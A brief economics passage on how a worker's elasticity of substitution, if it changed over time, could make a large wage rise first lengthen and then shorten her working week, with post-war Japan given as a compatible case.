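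With tastes like these, a rapid tenfold raise could lengthen the week before shortening it. If the worker's σ were effectively 0.6 at first and 1.75 eventually, and her employer allowed it, she would go from 40 hours to 57 and then down to 25. The sooner she got used to being rich, the sooner her hours would fall. Japan's late cut in hours after the war is compatible with such a delay.
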